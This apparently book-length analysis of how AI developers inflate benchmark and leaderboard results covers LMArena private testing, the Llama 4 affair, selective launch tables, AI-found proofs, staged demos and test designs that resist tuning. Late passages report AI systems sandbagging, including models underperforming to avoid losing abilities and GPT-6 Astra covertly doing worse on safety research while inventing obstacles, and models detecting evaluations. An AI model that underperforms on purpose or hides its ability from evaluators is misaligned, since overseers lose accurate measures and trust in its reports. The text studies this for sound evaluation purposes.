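To find models that developers were testing privately, the researchers collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the counts are approximate. Meta had 27 private variants in March alone, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's image leaderboard. Google had 10. They found none from university laboratories. Developers could see the results for all their variants and did not have to publish them.

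To measure how much luck affects scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of direct comparisons. The margins of error were around ±20 points, so a gap this size was not unusual. Two differently trained versions of a larger Cohere model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

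The operators of the site, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They estimated that a developer testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points from luck, and argued that this gain shrinks towards zero as new people vote. By the table above, a gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies that scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes. The researchers' simulation had produced larger gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how far apart the researchers chose to place the simulated variants.

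The operators have a stronger argument than their critics about luck, but they are less convincing about real differences between variants. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that these differences are not a problem because a benchmark should help find the best model. That is true if the variant that wins the most votes is also the most able, and a buyer wants to know whether it is.

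The researchers also object that developers had unequal access to data. Every battle gives a developer a new example of what voters ask. By the researchers' estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Some models from OpenAI and Google appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often because users prefer them. Private variants also collect data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

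Old prompts are useful because voters reuse some of them. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To see what a developer could gain from such data, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model, using Arena data for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o choosing the better reply.

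| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled and the MMLU score fell slightly, as would be expected from tuning to the test. However, a model could also get better at conversation without improving on a multiple-choice test like MMLU. LMArena also pointed out that no people voted in this experiment. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings agree closely with the Arena's, but that agreement might not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment shows a large gain on Arena-like prompts when an AI model is the judge, but the gain with human voters would probably be smaller.

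The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. This can distort the rankings because many of the Arena's comparisons are indirect. If model A beats B and B beats C, A ranks above C even if the two never met. If voters' questions change after a model is retired, its old battles no longer show how it would do now. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the rest.

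LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It had tested nine for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But the programmer Simon Willison noted that LMArena's first public reply did not address the most interesting charge, that a developer could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

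The researchers wanted LMArena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many a developer could test at once, for example to three. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site instead lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately, but treats a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. This rule removes most of the luck, but developers still benefit from choosing the variant that suits the voters, and readers still don't learn whether a model was the only candidate or the best of 27.

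### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison quoted on his blog, Meta cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" for its Maverick model. That score put the experimental version second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the version Meta released to the public, which was different, came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

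Luck could hardly explain a difference of 30 places. In the more than 2,000 battles that LMArena published, the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. When the site adjusted for style, it fell from second place to fifth, so length and formatting were probably only part of its appeal. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

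Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting up the model. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later gave a different account to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him saying "results were fudged a little bit" and reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats this as admitted manipulation. LeCun was well placed to know, but he also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to start his own company.

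Such a table can mislead even if every score in it is accurate. Suppose one version scores 80 in conversation and 60 in coding, and another scores 60 in conversation and 80 in coding. A developer that publishes 80 for both tasks is describing a system it doesn't offer. In this case the announcement did mention an experimental version, but readers had to notice the phrase and guess what it meant.

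### Entering the same model twice

Developers can also benefit from luck without testing privately. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who openly enter several models. Some have a good reason, since a model that will never top the main ranking may still come first among open-weight models or among those below a certain price. But a developer may also enter clones, meaning identical or nearly identical versions of one model.

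Hays and colleagues liken the benefit of entering extra copies of a model to a lottery ticket. Suppose two developers with equally good models submit one entry each. Each has a 50% chance of coming first. If one developer enters a second copy, it has two of the three entries, and its chance rises to two thirds. If the rival does the same, both are back at 50%, and voters have to spread their votes over twice as many entries.

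A clone can also shift the other models' scores, because they are now compared with it. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small when there are many votes, and that cloning therefore helps if a model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning. Many models at the top of the Arena are in that position. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the first-placed model won only 58% of its comparisons with the 20th. That is a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place, so even the 11 points of luck that LMArena accepts could raise a model by nearly four places.

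Under a proposed rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer ranks its own models before the site counts the votes. If the votes contradict the developer's order, the site gives all the models concerned the lowest of their scores. Suppose Cohere had ranked its two identical copies and put the one that scored 1,052 first. The votes favoured the other copy, which scored 1,069, so both would get 1,052. If Cohere had put the 1,069 copy first, that copy would have kept its score. Either way, the copy it ranked first would get the score it would have had without the clone, so Cohere would gain nothing by submitting a second copy.

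A developer can still gain slightly from the clone's effect on other models' scores. The upper limit on the total gain is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes for each pair of models, so quadrupling the votes halves that limit. If developers rank their models truthfully, the rule also makes the overall ranking more accurate, because developers know things about their models that the votes don't show. In simulations, the rule improved accuracy even when developers made some mistakes in their rankings.

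The rule would not have prevented the Llama 4 affair. It assumes that every entry is a public model, so it does not address variants that a developer tests and withdraws. It also does not distinguish votes won through ability from votes won through an appealing style.

### Comparison tables in launch announcements

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released new models. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the score tables published with them. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. The developers had tested their models under different conditions and disclosed only some of those conditions. The scores span 8 points, which is less than the 10.7 points that researchers gained on a similar test, in a case Marie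 cites, by improving the software around an unchanged model.

Many of the rivals' scores were second-hand. Google said it took most of them from the rivals' own reports, and Meta drew on its own tests, public leaderboards and other companies' announcements. OpenAI's table repeated a row of figures from Anthropic's. Marie sees nothing wrong with reusing a published score, which may be fairer than testing a rival's model with unfamiliar software. But a developer can search for the best settings for its own new model and compare the result with an older score that a rival got with less effort.

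The effect of settings can be very large, as two tables that covered the same pair of older models show:

| AutomationBench score | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Opus 5 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in both Meta's table and Anthropic's. But comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's score from Meta with Opus 5's from Anthropic would make GPT-5.6 Sol look far better. A developer that fills a table from several sources can introduce this kind of error even if it copies every number correctly.

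Internal benchmarks, which a developer builds and keeps to itself, leave even more room for selection. Outsiders cannot verify the scores, and they don't know how many other internal tests the developer ran. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 such tests, and the difference on each test varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. If it publishes only the three most favourable comparisons, its model will appear to lead by about 7 points on average.

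Leaving out a rival is harder to hide, because most readers know who the main competitors are. By the logic of unravelling, they should assume that a missing rival did better. But the omission can be innocent. Fable 5.1 was the first of the four September models to appear and GPT-6 Astra was the last, so Anthropic could not have included OpenAI's new scores. Readers can often tell whether an omission was innocent by checking if the rival had already published a score on that benchmark when the table came out.

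## What a success proves and what a failure does not

A buyer who relies on differences in cost has to guess what the same score would have cost a weaker developer. Some signals make this guess unnecessary because a sender without the quality cannot produce them at any cost. In *Animal Signals* (2003), the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper called such a signal an index and described its strength as physically dependent on the quality. A tiger that scratches a tree as high as it can reach leaves an index of its size, since a smaller tiger cannot reach the same spot.

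Some animals can exaggerate an index. A large red deer stag has a long vocal tract, which gives his roar deep resonances. Fitch and Reby (2001), in *The descended larynx is not uniquely human*, found that stags pull the larynx down as they roar, which makes them sound bigger. But a stag can't pull it past his breastbone. If all stags reach that limit, the biggest still sounds biggest, much as tuning AI systems equally leaves their ranking unchanged.

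Gazelles are a disputed case. When a predator approaches, some of them stot, springing into the air with all four legs held stiff. Biologists have proposed many explanations, but those who have studied stotting most closely think it probably signals to predators that the gazelle would be hard to catch. FitzGibbon and Fanshawe (1988) found that African wild dogs tended to chase the gazelles that stotted less often. It is less clear why a slow gazelle doesn't stot just as much. If its legs are too weak, stotting is an index. If it could stot but would lose too much ground to the predator, Grafen's explanation applies, and the signal's honesty depends on its cost. The distinction would matter if gazelles could practise leaping without becoming any faster.

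AI developers can practise in that way too, so a receiver should ask how likely a system without the ability would be to produce the same display. That probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Suppose an able system solves a certain problem once in 100 attempts and a weak one once in a million. A single success then multiplies the odds that the system is able by 10,000, even though able systems nearly always fail at the problem.

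### Proofs of open problems

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how many prime numbers there are up to a given size, and mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 150 years. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel rejects any Lean proof in which a step does not follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.

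Volunteers checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they excluded the remaining sources of error. Alpöge might have proved a slightly different, easier statement, so the volunteers used the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Lean's mathematical library. Two independent programs confirmed that the proof establishes exactly that version.

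The kernel might also have had a fault that let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike of such faults in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one to avoid doing the mathematics, as agents have exploited faults in the grading of benchmarks. Breitner had seen no agent try this unless asked to, but he still wrote a new checker and a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. His checker accepted Alpöge's proof, and so did Lean's kernel and several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages.

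Receivers can repeat all this with little effort. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker got through the full proof in under 28 minutes. Receivers also don't have to understand the proof to check it. Rubinstein (2026) offers a 265-page draft of a readable version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, but the draft still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

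Claude cannot have memorized this proof, because nobody had one. It could not have guessed the proof either, because the kernel rejects any proof with a wrong step. The usual objections to a high benchmark score therefore don't apply.

Four days later, OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, with a Lean version. The conjecture concerns shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Opposite corners of a cube are three edges apart, which is the number of sides, n = 6, minus the number of dimensions, d = 3. In 1957, Warren Hirsch asked whether corners are ever further apart than n − d. In 2010, Francisco Santos constructed a shape for which the distance is 1.05(n − d). Researchers then asked whether some fixed polynomial in n and d limits the distance for every shape, and the conjecture was that one does. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture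 is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepted the disproof without reading it, because Lean had checked it.

Specialists had disagreed about this conjecture, and Huiberts writes that most would not have bet either way. The model therefore couldn't have reached the right answer by repeating what experts believed. OpenAI also didn't write the question. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, notes that many recent AI results relate to questions he had posed or studied. A developer can choose which open problems to attempt, but it can't design a famous one to suit its system.

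In early December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems.

### Results that are not as new as they look

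A proof can be correct without being new. In October 2025, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. The label "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the answers, and Weil deleted the post.

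A system that had never proved anything could have done this if it was good at searching the literature. The episode was decent evidence that GPT-5 could find forgotten papers, which is useful, but Weil had presented it as evidence of something else. A proof checker would not have exposed the mistake, since Lean accepts a copied proof as readily as an original one. Novelty is hardly in doubt for the Riemann hypothesis, because an earlier proof would have been famous, but for an obscure problem somebody has to search. AGMAI, an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asks AI laboratories in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) to search the literature before they publish and to cite earlier papers even if the model rediscovered the ideas.

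A result can also be new to the public but not to the system. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) recounts the dispute that followed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They made a breakthrough on 15 August. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model on 28 August.

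OpenAI told Buckmaster that the model had not looked up user data. Buckmaster says he got no answer when he asked again whether OpenAI had trained it on the drafts. In the statements Willison quotes, neither side gives evidence that the drafts reached the model, but outsiders can't rule it out. OpenAI also says it launched the attempt after hearing rumours that two such problems had been solved, and even a rumour helps because it suggests that a solution is within reach.

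### What a proof does not reveal

A proof does not show which other problems the system failed to solve. Suppose a system can solve one open problem in a thousand. A developer that tries it on 4,000 problems has a 98% chance of having at least one success to announce. The success would be real, and perhaps no weaker system could have achieved it. But a mathematician who brings that system a problem of similar difficulty should expect it to fail.

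On 21 September, OpenAI said that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it hadn't yet published the proofs, so outsiders had only the company's word. AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. It then recommended that laboratories publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and the number of comparable problems the model had failed to solve.

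OpenAI followed part of this advice in October. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group represents one solved problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. That figure is more useful to a mathematician than the number of papers, though it depends on how OpenAI chose the problems.

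OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive kind of reasoning. This understates the computing used per success, because the failures used computing too. If each of the 4,000 attempts used the equivalent of three hours, the total was about 32 hours for each of the 372 successes. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that by the end of November OpenAI had disclosed neither the computing time nor the prompts for the Hirsch disproof.

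It is also hard to tell how much people contributed. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. Alpöge writes that after that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so some of the inspiration may have come from another company's system.

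Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have found the proof on its own. That goes beyond the evidence, since testing it would require running the same model without Alpöge. But Marcus is right that the proof shows what Claude and an exceptional mathematician can do together. A company that buys access to Claude gets the model without Alpöge's help. To separate the two contributions, one would want to see what Alpöge could do with a weaker model and what an ordinary mathematician could do with the model he used.

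People seem to have contributed much less to an earlier attempt. In August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work, and used 60 copies of itself to vet its approaches. Scientific American reports that the staff did little more than encourage it with phrases such as "keep going". Claude did not find a proof, but it made progress on a weaker statement about what share of the relevant numbers behave as the hypothesis predicts.

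A famous proof is also weak evidence of how reliable a system is on ordinary work. Mathematics with a proof checker is unusual because a system can discard every wrong answer before anybody sees it. A system that is wrong 99 times in 100 can still deliver only correct proofs. A lawyer who asks the same system about a contract has no such filter and may get a wrong answer. Even within mathematics, finding a proof and explaining it are separate skills. AGMAI had to ask laboratories not to release papers full of "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology".

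A result can also be difficult without being useful. Huiberts thinks the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture has limited practical relevance. The smallest shape in it has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real optimization software uses tricks that the conjecture doesn't cover.

### Staged demonstrations

Developers have also published demonstrations that a much weaker system could have matched. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and comment aloud as events unfolded. Google had made the video by giving the model still pictures and written prompts. In one scene, the person made the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini named the game. For that scene, Google had shown the model all three gestures together, with the hint that it was a game. Google described the prompts in a separate post, but a viewer would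 have concluded from the video that Gemini could follow live events.

Robot demonstrations have raised the same problem. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt, then added that it could not yet do this on its own. At a Tesla event that October, Optimus robots served drinks and talked with guests while people controlled them remotely for at least part of the time. A remotely operated robot still needs good hands and balance, so these displays were some evidence of Tesla's mechanical engineering, but no evidence that the robots could decide what to do, because an operator could do that for them.

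A live audience makes editing impossible but does not rule out remote control, as the Tesla event showed. An uncut recording doesn't reveal how many earlier attempts failed. Having an outsider choose the task after the developer has finished the system helps more. If a guest hands the robot an unfamiliar jacket, the developer can't have rehearsed with it. Hidden tests apply the same principle to benchmarks. The best evidence is an output that people can examine without trusting the developer's story. Anyone who doubts Alpöge's proof can download it and run a checker, whereas finding out whether Google edited a video requires information from Google.

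If the output isn't enough, the next best check is to try the system itself. Anyone who could have shown Gemini the three gestures one at a time would have learned within a minute whether it could do what the video suggested. But developers often demonstrate unreleased systems, so receivers have to wait to run this check.

### Why a failure sets no upper limit

If a system succeeds on a task it can't have seen, it must be capable of at least that much, given the help and computing it had. A failure does not show that the task is beyond it. After Claude's attempt in August, the mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the actual Riemann hypothesis. He may well have been right about the approaches, but anyone who concluded that Claude was nowhere near a proof was wrong within three months. In November it had a different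 approach, Alpöge's guidance, and perhaps a newer model.

A success can also be much stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose a system is equally likely to be able or weak, and that an able system solves a certain problem 30% of the time while a weak one never does. One success proves that the system is able. One failure lowers the probability that it is able from 50% to only 41%. Ten failures lower it to about 3%, but only if they are independent.

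Repeated failures often share a cause. The tester's software may not suit the system, or the time limit may be too short. For example, a tester who ran GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite with the worst of the available programs would have badly underestimated it. Suppose a tester starts at even odds that a system is able, and half of all able systems fail every attempt for such a reason. Even a thousand failures cannot then bring the probability that the system is able below one third. The same is true if half of all able systems fail on purpose.

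An able system can easily fail on purpose by giving wrong answers, so differential cost makes high scores credible but not low ones. A developer that wants customers has no reason to fake a low score, so buyers can usually take a poor result in a launch announcement as sincere. A regulator that tests for dangerous abilities can't make the same assumption, because the developer gains from a low score if a high one would bring extra legal duties or delay a release. The developer can get a low score without cheating, by putting little effort into finding the best prompts.

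A very low score can reveal that a system is deliberately answering wrongly. On 100 questions with four options each, a system that guesses every answer will get about 25 right, and rarely fewer than 15. A system that gets only 5 right must be able to identify many of the correct answers in order to avoid them. But this detects only crude attempts, because a system that deliberately gets about 25 right has the same score as one that is guessing.

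An AI system may itself benefit from a low score. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, gave models arithmetic questions and a document saying that a high score would lead the developer to remove some of their abilities. Several models did worse than when the document gave them a reason to do well. Because the researchers wrote the incentive into the test, the result shows that models can respond to such an incentive, but it doesn't show that they often face one.

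OpenAI later found underperformance that it had not set out to create. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and varied only their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

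The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The model instead did worse work without saying so. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this, and the company did not find the exact cause.

Alone, the 10% result would have looked like the limit of GPT-6 Astra's ability. Only the comparison with the 16% result showed that the model was holding back. But this comparison would miss a model that held back equally under both descriptions, so the 16% is only a lower limit on GPT-6 Astra's ability.

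AI systems can adjust their behaviour to a test only if they suspect that they are being tested, and many now suspect this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, reports on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This does not prove that the suspicion changed its behaviour. But only the other 4% of cases could show how the model acts when it does not suspect such an evaluation, and in some of those it may have suspected one without revealing it.

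A proof is equally good evidence of a system's ability whether or not the system knew it was being tested, because knowing about a test does not help a system prove a theorem that is beyond it. The possibility that it knew matters when a system can produce the reassuring result at will, for instance by failing a test of hacking skills or by following the rules until the test is over.

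## Tests designed so that tuning does not pay

Proof checkers can't verify most of the abilities that buyers care about, so buyers still depend on benchmarks. Benchmark designers cannot prevent tuning, but they can reduce what developers gain from it or make it more expensive. In the muddled-information model, where tuning adds kγ to a natural score, this means weakening the incentive k or reducing the differences in tuning ability γ.

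### Hidden questions

A hidden test is one whose items the developer cannot see before the system is scored, so memorized answers to old questions do not help. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early example from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones. The gap is too large to be luck, and memorization is a more likely explanation than the recent problems being harder.

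Truong and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) from its design (what the benchmark is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does). They would keep the content private and publish the design. The College Board does this with the SAT, an American college entrance exam, keeping current questions confidential but publishing detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology likewise tests face-recognition software on images that vendors never see, and publishes detailed results.

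Test questions are harder to keep secret with AI than with students. A student remembers only a little of an exam, but anyone who tests a commercial AI system has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer can record it. The developer doesn't receive the answers, but it can pay experts to write them. Unless the tester can prevent this, the questions are fully hidden from each developer only until its system is first tested.

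Hiding the questions also does not prevent training on similar ones. The 19-point lead of newer models on GSM8K disappeared once every model had been trained on the same mathematics problems, which did not need to include any test questions. A hidden version of GSM8K would probably have shown much the same lead. The more precisely a tester describes the test's design, the easier it is to write good training material for it.

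### Who could see FrontierMath

A test can also be hidden from some developers but not others. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch AI keeps to itself.

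Epoch AI had not made this clear to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said its contract had limited what it could disclose and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

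These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. It can try several versions of a model on the real problems and release the best, or find out which branches of mathematics need more practice. OpenAI's rivals couldn't do either. In Frankel and Kartik's model, scores become less informative because developers differ in their ability to tune, so a test that only one developer can see may give a worse ranking than a test that everyone can see.

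A model whose developer tuned to the other problems should do worse on the holdout set, but this check is weak if the holdout is small. For example, if the holdout contained 50 problems and the rest of the benchmark 250, and a model would solve 30% of each without tuning, the gap between the two scores would have a standard error of about 7 points. Epoch AI could then be confident of inflation only if the gap were larger than about 14 points.

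Outsiders also can't look for mistakes in questions they can't see. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Only 12 of the current 338 problems are public. But publishing questions does not guarantee that anyone finds the errors quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public from the start, but OpenAI took a year and a half to report how many of the benchmark's hardest tasks were faulty.

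A secret test becomes less useful as systems improve, even if its questions never leak. Suppose physicists build a test from 50 of their unpublished calculations, and a system gets 49 right. It could not have memorized the answers, so the result would be strong evidence that it can do well-defined problems of this kind. But the test could hardly show whether the next system is better, since only one problem is left to solve.

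### What it costs to replace used-up questions

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this loss of precision. They write a system's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B.

Here q is the system's true quality, ξ is systematic error such as inflation, ε is random error, and B is the benchmark's validity, the sum of how well each question still separates the leading systems. A question contributes most when its difficulty matches the systems' level, little when they all pass or all fail, and nothing once it has fully leaked.

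Suppose a benchmark starts with 100 equally useful questions, and systems improve until 60 of them no longer separate the leaders. B falls to 40% of its original value, so the random error grows to 2.5 times its original size. If half of the remaining questions then leak, the error grows to five times its original size. Systems can improve this quickly. Truong and colleagues note that they reached the top of GLUE, a set of language tasks, within a year of its launch. New questions restore B, but they don't reduce ξ if the inflation comes from practice with the format.

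Each replacement question has to be about as hard as the best systems can manage. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question rises ever faster with its difficulty, because fewer people can write the harder ones. They also argue that private companies will write too few. If a new question is worth $50,000 in total to everyone who relies on the benchmark, but the company that runs the benchmark can capture only a fifth of that, the company will not pay more than $10,000 for it.

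The argument about private companies is convincing, since most people who use a score pay nothing for it. The evidence on cost is weaker. It comes from one labour platform, micro1, and covers just over a thousand professionals, whose pay includes a premium for evaluation work that needs judgement and is hard to reduce to rules. This shows that expert judgement is expensive, but not that the price of a useful question rises faster and faster as AI improves. A physicist who has just finished an unpublished calculation already has a hard question and its answer, and may provide them for little money.

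### Choosing tasks at random

A developer that cannot see a test's questions may still know which kinds of task it covers and neglect the rest. Truong, Wang and colleagues propose in *Strategic Evaluation* also hiding which tasks the test covers and choosing them at random.

Suppose society cares equally about programming, translation, law and medicine. A developer has 100 units of effort, and its score on each task is ten times the square root of the effort it spends there. If the published test covers only programming, the developer spends everything on programming. It scores 100 on the test, but its average across the four tasks is 25. If the tester will instead pick one of the four at random, the developer does best by spending 25 units on each and scores 50 on all of them.

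A developer will prepare for law and medicine so long as it thinks they might come up, even if the tester has no tests for them. A tester can therefore encourage work on abilities it cannot measure, provided that developers overestimate what it can measure. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee this, because developers gain nothing from working on tasks outside the set.

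They also prove a limit on what society loses if the developer's guess about the test is wrong. The loss is at most

4B × d,

where B is now the largest difference between any two models on any task, and d measures how far the developer's beliefs are from society's priorities, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the developer in the example expects only programming and translation, d is 0.5. It splits its effort between those two, and its average falls from 50 to about 35. The formula allows a loss of 200 points here, which is no help, since scores only go up to 100. No loss can exceed B, so the guarantee means something only when d is below a quarter.

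One random task also gives a very noisy score. If a system's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, a test on one task has a typical error of 20 points, and a test on eight tasks has an error of 7. But developers see which tasks come up, and gradually learn which ones the tester really uses. After t rounds with k tasks each, the limit on society's loss is

4B × kt / (kt + N),

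where N is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 tasks and eight in each round, this guarantee becomes useless after about 17 rounds. With one task in each round, it lasts for about 133.

The remedy is to keep adding neglected tasks, for instance when users report failures that the test missed. Truong and colleagues derive a rule for how many tasks to use if the tester corrects a share ρ of its selection each round. For scores between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of σ, the best number is

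k* = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ).

With 400 tasks, a σ of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.1, k* is about 2. A score from two tasks would have a typical error of about 21 points on a scale of 100, which few leaderboards would accept. The rule recommends so few tasks because it simply adds the variance of the score to the loss from neglected tasks. A tester who cares more about precision should use more tasks.

These results have been tested only in a simulation. Truong and colleagues took the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and estimated eight underlying skills. They then simulated a tester who knew about only four of the skills. A simulated developer that knew about all eight, and had enough practice tasks, came close to what was best for society when the tester chose tasks at random. It did not when the test was published, however many tasks the tester used.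 The simulation shows that the effect can be large, but not that real companies would respond this way, because the simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes.

Testers may also be unable to add tasks quickly enough. The operators of HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds a year. Choosing tasks at random makes tuning to a single task less useful, because 20 extra points on one task out of ten add only two points on average, but a rich developer can tune to all ten.

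### Giving every model the same preparation

In tune-before-test, also called train-before-test, the tester trains every model on the same examples and then scores each one on separate questions. Because every model gets this preparation, a developer gains little by having done it already.

Zhang and colleagues applied this protocol to 61 openly available models and 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training examples. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, going through the examples five times. They tried three training speeds and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions.

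They then measured how well the benchmarks agreed about which models were better, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the preparation to 0.76 with it, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs of models, on average, instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

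| Average agreement (Kendall's τ) | Direct scoring | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Between all 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Between NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Between the benchmarks and skill at predicting new text | 0.48 | 0.74 |

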